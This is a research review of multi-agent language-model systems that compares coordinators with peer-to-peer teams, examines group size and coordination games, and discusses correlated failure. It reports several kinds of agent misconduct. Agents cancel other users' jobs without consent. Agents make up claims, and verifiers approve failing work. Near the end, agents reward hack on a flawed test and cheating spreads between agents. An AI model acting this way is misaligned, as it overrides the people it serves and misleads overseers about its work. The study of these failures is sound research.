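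A high score did not always mean that agents had cooperated. Any agent could cancel any job. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it did not. The group got more of its important work done, but some users lost jobs that their agents had not agreed to give up.

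### A software release, a group order and a full clinic

In three scenarios, four programmers each want a faulty change fixed and added to a shared program before a release, but the test machines don't have time for all the changes. With Opus 5, peer-to-peer teams delivered 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for coordinators. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%.

Both the team agents and the coordinator had instructions to get the most valuable set of changes into the release, but each team agent started with only its own user's account of why a change mattered. When a team added two changes, it added the more valuable one first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random order and at least 97% for the coordinators.

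Another 25 scenarios concern personal assistants that arrange a meal or a trip for 4, 8 or 16 people. One person makes a request that affects the rest. Darius, for example, has coeliac disease and asks his group not to spend its $92 budget on a special gluten-free meal for him, because two gluten-free side dishes will do. An order that respects this wish costs $91.90.

Opus 5 honoured the request in 88% of runs when it acted as a coordinator, and Sonnet 5 did so in 75%. Peer-to-peer teams of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 honoured it in 44% and 37% of runs, respectively, and silent teams rarely did.

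The teams usually failed even though someone had passed the request on. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it either worked for the person with the request or had been sent a message about it. But that agent could see the request when it placed the order or booking in only 47% to 67% of runs. The platform delivered a message only after the recipient had finished its current turn, so an agent could place the order while the message was still waiting.

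If the agent had not read the request, the order met it 19% to 36% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% if the agent had read it. Even the higher range is below what the two Claude coordinators achieved, so late reading explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The last 24 scenarios take place at a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move another patient's routine appointment. A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. Each caller has a separate agent, so the teams have 17 to 52 agents.

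In half of these scenarios, a patient gives all the important facts in one call. In the other half, the facts are spread across separate calls. For example, Dennis Ashfold, who takes a blood thinner, rings to postpone next week's blood test. Later his daughter rings about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put him on an antibiotic. Together these facts mean he needs the test today, but a different agent took each call.

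| Model | One call: team | One call: coordinator | Scattered: team | Scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 83% | 70% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 89% | 45% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 97% | 57% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 83% | 92% | 68% | 76% |

Messages did not help most of these teams. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, silent teams with Opus 5 succeeded 81% of the time and peer-to-peer teams 70%. Silent teams did at least as well with every model except GPT-5.6-terra, where they were three percentage points behind. That exception may be partly due to the testing software, which shut down agents after five empty replies in a row and so left some patients' calls unanswered.

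The silent agents could all still read the patients' notes and the calendar, which may have been enough to coordinate. Sending a message also ended an agent's turn, so an agent that wrote to a colleague before booking its patient risked losing time. Whatever the reason, adding a messaging channel can make a team perform worse if the team already has a good shared record.

### What the gap measures

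The difference in performance between a coordinator and a peer-to-peer team cannot be attributed to failed coordination alone, because the coordinator also starts with every user's request and no other agent can undo its decisions.

The effect of information is the easiest to separate. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, divide a planner's risk of failure into two parts:

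risk = V(H) + e(H)

Here H is everything the planner has been told. V(H) is the risk that would remain even if the planner made the best possible decision with that information, and e(H) is the extra risk from using the information badly. Thinking longer can reduce only e(H). To reduce V(H), the planner has to receive better reports or go back to the original records.

The clinic results suggest that models differ in how much trouble they have getting facts to the right agent and how much they have acting on them. GPT-5.6-sol's team was 4 points behind its coordinator when each patient gave all the facts in one call, and 36 points behind when the facts were scattered, so most of its difficulty was in getting the facts to the right agent. Opus 5's team was 12 points behind in one condition and 14 in the other. In 80% of the scattered cases that it missed, some agent had all the facts by the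 end, and in 57% the acting agent had them at its last action. Opus 5's team would probably have gained more from acting on the information it already had than from getting more.

The effect of authority is harder to isolate because the main comparison doesn't include a team whose agents all start with every user's request but still have to agree on what to do. If such a team did worse than the coordinator, missing information could not explain the difference.

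The arrangements also gave agents different aims. In the computing scenarios, the researchers told the coordinator to do its best for everyone, while each team agent heard from one user who wanted their own jobs done. Some of the gap may therefore reflect conflict between agents loyal to different users rather than miscoordination. The overall gap is still the right number for deciding whether to give each user a separate agent, but anyone trying to explain it has to separate several causes. Some teams caught up with their coordinators after the researchers added a leader or clearer instructions.

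Unequal computing probably doesn't explain the teams' poor results. The agents had no individual token budgets, and the teams seem to have used far more tokens than the coordinator. An Opus 5 peer-to-peer team used about 3.4 billion tokens in one run of the 74 scenarios outside the software release. All the arrangements together used 5.4 billion, so the coordinator used at most 2 billion. Equal budgets would probably have made the teams look worse.

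Paliskara and colleagues screened the clinic scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time. This ensured that the tasks were possible, but it also selected cases that suited a coordinator, which may have favoured the coordinator in the comparison. They also had to discard about a fifth of Opus 5's peer-to-peer runs on the computing budget because of provider errors, and this could have biased that comparison in either direction.

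The general result doesn't depend on a few unusual scenarios. On the computing budget, the coordinator beat the peer-to-peer team in 102 of 122 combinations of model and scenario. The researchers had to assign a value to each job, but when they tried a thousand other sets of values that kept the jobs in the same order of priority, the number of scenarios each model's coordinator won rarely changed by more than two.

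The users were simulated, however, and language models helped write all the scenarios. Real people might notice a bad dinner order and complain before anyone paid for it. The main scores come from records of what the agents did, but AI judges decided whether an agent had consented to a takeover or made up a claim about someone. Nobody checked those judgements against human ones.

One of these judges found made-up claims in 58% of Opus 5's peer-to-peer runs with personal assistants and 53% of Sonnet 5's. It did not examine the coordinators' runs, so these figures can't show whether working in a team makes agents more likely to make claims up.

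### Teams with one goal

When all the agents work for the same principal, there is no conflict between users, and teams sometimes do better than a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same tools and the same limit on total steps. The table gives the change in the average success rate relative to a single agent.

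| Tasks | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

On financial analysis, the best teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could study regulatory filings while others studied different parts of the question. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the third agent could see everything it needed. Messages then used up steps that the team could have spent on the task.

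Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is better treated as a tendency than a threshold, because on office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time, teams whose members discussed the problem with one another still did slightly better. The researchers' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it picked the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing.

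A single agent can often do what the team does. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) had one agent play every role in turn, with the same instructions the separate agents would have received. If the model, the instructions and the conversation so far are the same, each possible next message has the same probability with one agent as with a team. Because this holds at every step, the probability of the whole conversation is also the same. The proof assumes that tools behave predictably and that a fixed rule chooses who goes next based only on what has happened so far.

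Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model, on six sets of coding, mathematics and reading questions. With workflows from their own design method, the single agent matched or slightly beat the team on all six. With workflows from an existing method, the single agent did better on one set, tied on one and scored up to 3.7 points lower on the others. The single agent was usually cheaper because it didn't have to reread the shared conversation each time the role changed. On one set of questions, the estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53.

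The argument doesn't cover agents that run on different models, and it applies to agents with private information only if the single agent is allowed to see all of it. A company that separates two agents so that one can check the other would lose that independent check by merging them, even if the merged agent scored just as well.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, a later study with the same lead author, enforced such a separation. A planner could read the full requirements but not change any files. An executor could change files but saw only a short brief. A verifier decided whether to approve the result. The researchers also ran a solo agent with full access and a restricted agent that had the executor's tools but not the full requirements. This lets them calculate how much of the value of the missing requirements a team recovers:

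(team − restricted) / (solo − restricted)

Suppose the restricted agent scored 40, the solo agent 80 and the team 70. The team would have recovered three quarters of the gap between the restricted agent and the solo agent. Without the restricted agent's score, the team's 70 could mean either that the planner passed on the requirements well or that the executor hardly needed them.

On 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash, teams scored on average only half a point more than a single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But teams scored 15.7 points more on the fifth of tasks where the single agent had done worst, and 7 to 10 points less on the three fifths where it had done best.

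Some of that pattern is probably luck. A solo agent that had a bad run by chance would tend to do better on a second attempt, even without a team. Sorting the tasks by one set of solo runs and comparing the teams with another set would remove this effect. A similar pattern appears across models, which is somewhat reassuring. Separating the roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate by 20 points but that of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 by only 2. However, the weakest models did worse in teams, mainly because they misused tools or ran out of space for the conversation.

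When the verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49% of the time, or 22% if missing verdicts count as refusals. They often repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. Removing the verifier from the Gemini teams raised their average score by 5.5 points.

### When a team is worth having

A team of agents is most likely to outperform a single agent when the task divides into parts that can be done at the same time and a single agent does poorly on it. A team may also help when the material is too long for one agent to use well, or when different models are good at different parts. If each step depends on the last, or one agent can already do the whole task, the extra messages between agents are more likely to hinder the work.

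Saving time can also be a good reason to use a team. Ten agents working in parallel may finish in an hour what would take one agent ten hours, and a comparison that equalises only tokens leaves out this advantage. A team can also be worthwhile when the answer matters far more than the amount of computing used. Paliskara and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, which came from many agents working together. To find out whether the team was essential or only the total amount of computing mattered, someone would have to give a single agent the same problem and computing budget.

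## Testing larger and smaller groups

To find out how group size affects coordination, an experimenter should change only the number of agents. This is hard because either each agent's share of the facts and tokens or the group's total must change too. Suppose ten agents share 100 facts and a million tokens. If twenty agents share the same amount, each starts with half as much. If each agent's share stays the same, the group has twice as much in total.

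A guessing game called group binary search avoids most of this problem. Each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't talk or see one another's numbers. After each round they all get the same feedback, either the direction of the error ("too low") or its exact size ("too low by 25"). A larger group gets the same kind of feedback and the same limit of 15 rounds, and there are no private facts to divide among the players.

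### Why full correction fails in a group

Suppose the total is 10 too low. A player alone would add 10 and win. If two players each add 10, the total is 10 too high. If each then subtracts 10, it is 10 too low again, so the total swings back and forth for ever. With three players, the total goes from 10 too low to 20 too high and then to 40 too low. The error keeps doubling until the guesses reach the limits of the game.

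In general, if each of n players corrects a fraction r of the error, the total moves by nr times the error, which leaves

new error = (1 − nr) × old error

If each of n players corrects a fraction r of the error, the error shrinks when nr is between 0 and 2, and it disappears in one round when r is 1/n. In a group of 16, each player should therefore correct a sixteenth of the error, and the error grows if they all correct more than an eighth.

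Players can only change their numbers by whole amounts, which makes this harder. When 16 players are 10 short, each player's equal share is less than 1, so some have to add to their numbers while others stay put, and they have no way to agree on who does which. If the total is 1 too low and all 16 add 1, it becomes 15 too high. If each player instead adds 1 with probability one sixteenth, the best probability they could choose, exactly one of them does so only 38% of the time.

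*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, by Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, compares four language models with people who had played the game in an earlier experiment. The table shows how often groups hit the target when they knew the exact size of the error. The models in the table reasoned step by step before each guess.

| Players | People | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
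|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 98% | 100% | 98% | 77% | 48% |
| 4–7 | 64% | 72% | 80% | 12% | 4% |
| 10–17 | 50% | 45% | 30% | 0% | 5% |

Both people and models did worse in larger groups. The two DeepSeek models did about as well as people or better in groups of up to seven, while the other two models nearly always failed in groups of more than three. The bottom row's figures are rough because it covers only four groups that each played five games with this feedback.

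Most models did better with less information. In groups of four to seven, Llama 3.3 won 76% of games when it learned only the direction of the error, compared with 4% when it learned the exact size. DeepSeek-V3 won all of its games in these groups with directions alone, while people won 48%. The derivation suggests that knowing the exact size hurts because an agent that knows the total is 25 too low may try to add all 25 itself.

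### Overcorrection and constant switching

Maini and colleagues also measured how strongly each group as a whole reacted to an error, which corresponds to nr in the formula. People averaged 0.77, so about 23% of the error remained after each round. The models averaged 1.39, so they overshot by about 39% of the error.

Overshooting by 39% slows the correction but doesn't prevent it. At these rates, an error of 40 would fall below 1 in three rounds for people and four for models, so the average reaction can't explain why most large groups of models were still wrong after 15 rounds.

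Part of the explanation is that some models reacted much more strongly than average. Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning step by step in groups of four to seven, had a reaction of 1.92. At that strength, one correction turns an error of 100 into an error of 92 in the opposite direction, and about 31 would remain after 14 corrections.

DeepSeek-V3 had a different problem when it answered without reasoning first. Its groups of two and three had a reaction of 0.74, which should have brought them quickly to the target, but they failed in 30% of games, compared with 2% for people. In the failed games they finished only 1.2 away from the target on average, unable to make the last small correction.

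That correction usually requires most players to keep their guesses, and the models rarely did. Their games often started with nearly every agent changing its number, and many agents were still changing theirs near the end. People changed their numbers less and less as they approached the target. Some people kept the same number for a whole game, which no model did in any condition. These people made up 4% of players in the smallest groups, 12% in the middle ones and 19% in the largest.

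A large group behaves like a smaller one when some players hold still. If k of the n players never move and the rest each correct a fraction r of the error, each round multiplies the error by 1 − (n − k)r instead of 1 − nr. Three players who each try to correct the whole error will fail, but if two of them hold still, the third can fix it in one round.

To test whether switching guesses contributed to failure, the researchers trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to repeat its previous guess. During training, the chance that it did so rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Groups tended to win more games and finish sooner with versions from the middle of training. This makes sense because agents have to change their guesses to correct the total, but they keep disturbing it if they always change them.

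Instructions were less effective. The researchers told agents in groups of two and three to find a steady role that differed from the others', and showed them the group's total. With exact feedback, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash needed more rounds on average, and only Llama 3.3 needed fewer. The researchers did not test the instruction in larger groups, which have more to gain from such roles.

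### Agreeing on one answer

Group binary search is hard partly because the players have to act differently from one another, whereas in other tasks they all have to settle on the same thing. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent announced a number and a reason to all the others, then voted on whether to stop. A group succeeded if at least two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the agents held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

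Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Nearly all the failed groups ran out of time rather than settling on an invalid number. The success rate fell much less than it would have if each group of sixteen had acted as four independent groups of four, which would all succeed only about 5% of the time (0.466^4).

The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as group size. Some agents were warned that saboteurs might be present, although none were. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it, and its groups took half as long to agree without it. The choice of model mattered most: Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs overall, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Both models are small, and Berdoz and colleagues ran each setting only 25 times, so it is uncertain how much success declines as groups grow.

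Stronger models are much better at reaching simple agreement. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) arranged 4, 8 or 16 agents in networks where each could message only its neighbours. One task was to agree on either 0 or 1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time. With only two options, though, copies of one model might choose the same digit without coordinating.

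Other tasks in the same study required agents to make different choices that fitted together. In one, the agents had to sort themselves into a limited number of groups so that no two neighbours shared a group. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 62% of runs. Results generally got worse as the networks grew. The researchers also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with 20 to 100 agents, and at 100 its success rate was close to zero on all five tasks.

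That near-zero success rate doesn't show that the individual agents got much worse, because a run counted as a success only if the whole network met the requirements. As in the minimum-effort game, one agent could spoil the result for everyone. If each agent independently had a 97% chance of choosing correctly, a network of 100 would succeed only about 5% of the time.

Grötschla and colleagues also gave larger networks more rounds of messages, because a message needs more steps to cross a larger network and some tasks would have been impossible with too few rounds. But more rounds also give each agent a longer conversation to keep track of. The task therefore changes as the network grows, whether the number of rounds is fixed or increased.

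### The same job, or the same work for each agent

The right comparison depends on the decision it supports. A company that wants to split one job among more agents should test groups of different sizes on the same job with the same total budget. A company that wants to know whether twice as many agents can do twice as much work should keep the work and budget per agent constant. Computer scientists make the same distinction when they run a program on more processors, and call the first case strong scaling and the second weak scaling.

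When the total budget is fixed, each added agent leaves less for the others. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyses this case mathematically and argues that a group of coordinating agents beats the best single agent on the same budget under some conditions but must fail under others.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests eight models in groups of 10 and 20 agents while keeping each agent's work nearly fixed. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four of 100 pieces of information, which are spread among the agents at the start. Sending information costs nothing, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's revenue.

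The 20 agents shared the same 100 pieces, so each started with 5 instead of 10. On average, an agent with 10 pieces has to ask for 3.6 of the four it needs for a task, and an agent with 5 has to ask for 3.8. The number of agents who can answer also doubles, so each agent should receive only slightly more requests at the start.

In 20 rounds, agents that always asked, answered and submitted promptly would complete about 204 tasks in a group of 10 and 400 in a group of 20. Six of the eight models completed a smaller share of these maximums in the larger group. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 79% to 73%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 41% to 20%. The two weakest models barely changed, with o3 going from 17% to 18% and GPT-4.1-mini from 6% to 7%.

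Doubling the group therefore increased total output for every model except DeepSeek-R1, but usually did not double it. DeepSeek-R1's results varied so much between runs that even its large drop is uncertain.

Yadav and colleagues report a much steeper fall in how often agents submit tasks once they have the information, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. But the figures for 20 agents equal the total number of completed tasks divided by 400, which is a different measure. The rates at which agents answered requests also look unreliable, because for all eight models the rate with 20 agents is 85% of the rate with 10, to within rounding. The task totals are therefore safer to compare.

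### When the task grows with the group

In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied group size in two games and found opposite effects. In Shape Factory, each agent makes one shape cheaply but needs other shapes to fill its orders, so they have to trade. In DayTrader, each agent repeatedly chooses between a private investment and a shared pool that can earn more for the group. After every action, the researchers asked agents about the situation, their partners' intentions and their own plans, and measured how similar the answers were.

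As groups grew, agents' answers became less similar in Shape Factory and more similar in DayTrader. Greater similarity did not mean better teamwork. Judging from the logs, agents in larger DayTrader groups seem to have increasingly agreed that it was safer to invest privately, because others might take advantage of anyone who contributed to the pool.

Earnings in DayTrader also depended on the model and its instructions. With basic instructions, GPT-5.5's average earnings fell from 2,803 in groups of three to 1,997 in groups of nine. With instructions based on theories of collaboration, Claude 4.6 Sonnet's average earnings rose from 5,143 to 15,005 for the same increase in group size.

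In Shape Factory, the task changed with group size. Agents in groups of eight traded four kinds of shape and had four orders each, while those in groups of ten traded five kinds and had five orders each. With basic instructions, the share of GPT-5.5 agents that filled all their orders fell from 37.5% in groups of eight to 10% in groups of ten. But five orders are harder to complete than four, even if coordination is just as good. The percentages also correspond to three agents out of eight and one out of ten, so each may come from a single run.

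A better experiment would divide one set of facts and jobs among 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents, with the same total budget each time. It would then repeat the test with each agent's share held constant. In both versions, a single agent would also attempt the whole job, to show how much harder the job itself had become. The researchers would report each agent's accuracy and whether the whole group succeeded, because group success tends to fall as groups grow even when individual accuracy doesn't.

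### Tasks that divide cleanly and tasks that do not

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 agents on computing problems, with the data split equally among them. Each agent had the same amount of data at every group size, so a group of 100 had fifty times as much in total as a pair. For comparison, a single agent received all the data at once at every group size.

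Some of the problems are easy to split among agents. To find the largest number in a long list, each agent can find the largest in its own part, and one agent can then compare the results. Others, such as sorting a list, are harder to split because any number may have to move to any position, and in this study every agent also had to give the complete answer. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A team's score is the share of its agents that gave the right answer.

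| Agents | Divides cleanly: single agent | Divides cleanly: team | Does not divide: single agent | Does not divide: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | 60% | 9% |
| 50 | 33% | 18% | 27% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

On the cleanly divided problems, the team's score falls from 82% with two agents to 10% with a hundred. Much of this decline must come from the larger amount of data, because the single agent's score also falls, from 97% to 20%, and it has nobody to coordinate with. The team kept 85% of the single agent's score with two agents and 50% with a hundred, which is a real loss but much smaller than the team's score alone would suggest.

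On the problems that don't divide, coordination was the main difficulty even in the smallest teams. Teams of two scored about half as much as a single agent, teams of ten scored 15% as much, and teams of fifty scored nothing. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models in the study, followed a similar pattern. As its teams grew from 2 to 100 agents, their results fell from 85% to 41% on problems that divide cleanly and from 36% to 0% on the others.

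The most common fault was answering too early. In one group of 100, an agent answered after contacting only 28 of the others. In other runs, the agents received all the data but still got the final calculation wrong, or split into camps with different answers. Sometimes one agent became the leader without being told to. This was a natural way to find the largest number, but it made results worse on problems that can't be divided, because the leader had too much data to process.

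Anthropic's search for security flaws is a practical example of work that is easy to divide. The 45 agents shared a forum and had instructions to search 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

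The group whose agents could talk to each other found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3. But the independent agents had to stay within the core directories, and about half of the group's finds were outside them. In the core directories alone, the group found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' 3.

Freedom to choose where to search may therefore explain much of the group's advantage. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would have been worthwhile. The experiment can't show the effect of group size, because Anthropic did not run the same search with a smaller group. To measure the value of communication alone, Anthropic would have to let independent agents search anywhere, using the same number of tokens as the group.

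### Older and newer models

Anthropic did vary group size in a task with many more dependencies. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a single text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. To add work to the main version of the game, an agent submitted a proposed change, which somebody then had to merge.

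With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that made it into the game fell steeply as groups grew. In groups of 80, Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes and Opus agents proposed 980. They left most of these unfinished, often because several agents had edited the same files.

Newer models merged most of their changes even in large groups, but agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by avoiding each other's work. The typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in the files it worked on, so its changes had little to conflict with. In effect, these agents made a task with many dependencies easier to divide. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

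Anthropic also tried assigning agents to specialised teams and putting one agent in charge as chief executive, but neither made much difference. The choice of model mattered far more, as it did in group binary search and in the test of agreement. Most of the other size comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025, and it is therefore risky to apply their results to current systems.

A high merge rate is also only a partial measure of success. The newer models had become much better at combining their work, but the games were consistently poor, even though 80 agents had eight times as much total working time as 10 in the same 12 hours. The games did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were almost impossible to understand.

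## Testing whether agents fail together

When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same moment to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code). Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have clashed over this name only 35% of the time, so a test with a single pair would probably have missed the problem. Testing a pair also can't show how far a habit spreads, because there is no third agent to pick it up.

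Correlated failure means that agents fail together more often than independent agents would. It can happen when many copies of an agent make the same choice, or when behaviour spreads from agent to agent.

### How correlation weakens a backup

Suppose two agents attempt the same task, each fails 10% of the time, and the second is there as a backup. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. In general,

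P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each agent's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With ρ at 0.5, both fail 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the time. The backup still helps, but much less than it seems to.

If both agents have to succeed, the same correlation raises their joint success rate from 81% to 85.5%, because more of the failures fall on the same tasks. Multiplying the agents' individual rates therefore overestimates how reliable a backup is and underestimates the reliability of a chain of steps.

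For larger groups, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all the agents fail together. Suppose sixteen copies each fail on 10% of tasks. They succeed or fail together on half of all tasks, and their results are independent on the other half. Each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and all sixteen fail together on 5% of tasks. If the copies' chance of failing instead varies from task to task, following a beta distribution, the pairs can have the same correlation while all sixteen fail together on only 0.9% of tasks. Sixteen independent agents would all fail on one task in ten quadrillion.

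Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured correlated failure in 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one did. In the example above, that share would be 38% if the agents' failures had a correlation of 0.5 and 5% if they were independent. Giving one agent a different model weakened the correlation significantly, but choosing a model from a different company made no clear further difference.

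Some of the 90% may come from the first agent passing on bad work rather than from shared weaknesses, so the effect of changing the model is more informative. But changing the model can reduce the overlap just by changing one agent's failure rate. If one agent fails 10% of the time and the other 30%, both can fail in at most a third of the cases in which either does, however closely their failures match. The odds ratio, which Bhardwaj and colleagues also report, avoids this problem.

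### When it helps to be alike

If two copies of an agent each independently pick option A 90% of the time, they make the same choice 82% of the time and different choices 18% of the time. If they toss coins instead, both figures are 50%. The shared preference for A helps when they need to choose the same option and hurts when they need to choose different ones.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of the same model in one-round games. The copies couldn't communicate but knew they were playing the same model. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 the worst possible result. Most of the 11 open-weight models scored above 0 when the players had to make the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when they had to make different choices.

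Two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well at both, but Sinishaw and colleagues tested them only in pairs, because larger games would have cost too much. With four to six players and three options, nearly all the open-weight models scored below 0 on most types of game.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains that identical agents with identical information provably can't reach the best result in some games unless something makes them act differently. Suppose sixteen agents must each choose one of sixteen jobs. If they all reason their way to the same job, they cover one. If each chooses at random, they cover about ten on average. They can do better still if each announces a random number and they take jobs in the order of their numbers. With 20 random bits each, the chance of a tie is about one in 9,000.

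Anthropic found that agents made similar choices even when they could communicate. It asked a group of agents to work together while each built something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures. When similar agents match each other's prices, the agents benefit from their similarity but their customers don't.

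In another experiment, Anthropic's agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs. The agents' similarity may have made this worse, but very different agents might have done the same, since each has a reason to ask more often than its rivals.

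Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and run on different companies' models. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules. Whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

### Five agents and five forks

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. In one example, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, each waits for ever for the other fork, which is called a deadlock.

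In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to five models. When all the agents acted at once without messages, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. Each model had only 20 to 30 runs, so GPT-5.2 may have done no worse than random, but the other four clearly did. The researchers then changed the arrangement for Gemini.

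| Arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|
| Five agents, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at random | 0% |
| Rule that even-numbered agents reach right first and odd-numbered agents left | 0% |
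| Ten agents, no messages | 10% |

One round of messages probably failed because the agents all announced their plans at once, so their plans could be as similar as their moves. With more rounds, agents can respond to the messages they have read. But three rounds needed four to five times as many calls to the model, while the rule about forks needed only one extra paragraph of instructions and produced more meals.

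The larger group did better here, unlike in group binary search. The classic deadlock occurs only when every agent holds exactly one fork at the same moment. If the 30 steps in a run were independent and doubling the group squared the chance of deadlock at each step, a 90% deadlock rate would fall to about 15%, close to the 10% that Hasan and BusiReddyGari observed.

Taking turns also removed the problem for most models, but Claude Opus 4.5 agents still got stuck in 60% of runs, mainly because they kept waiting. Reasoning about other agents can also make coordination worse. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), copies of a model tried to predict which of the equally good targets the others would choose. Each copy only reproduced its own uncertainty, and copies that needed to meet went to different targets.

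### Spread or resemblance

If many agents on a project cheat, they may have learned to cheat from one another, or they may share a model that tends to cheat or instructions that encourage it. Three controls help to separate these explanations.

| Cause | No-contact control: agents cannot see one another | Random exposure: some agents see a colleague cheat | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared model** | They still act alike | Those agents cheat no more than the rest | Agents act less alike |
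| **Shared surroundings** | They still act alike | Those agents cheat no more than the rest | Agents may still act alike |
| **Spread** | The likeness disappears | Those agents cheat more than the rest | Cheating can pass between models |

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used the first two controls in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code specially to pass a test, and to report the task if it was impossible.

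In one experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record of their teammates' work was still empty, so they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Without a control group of agents that had no contact with each other, cheating caused by the instructions could easily have been mistaken for cheating that spread between agents.

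Another way to detect spread is to run many separate groups. A shared model makes the groups similar, but spread can make them diverge because each group builds on its own early choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues used this design with 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). The agents recommended songs after reading the lyrics. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents couldn't see any recommendations, while 16 populations of 720 agents could see a running total of recommendations.

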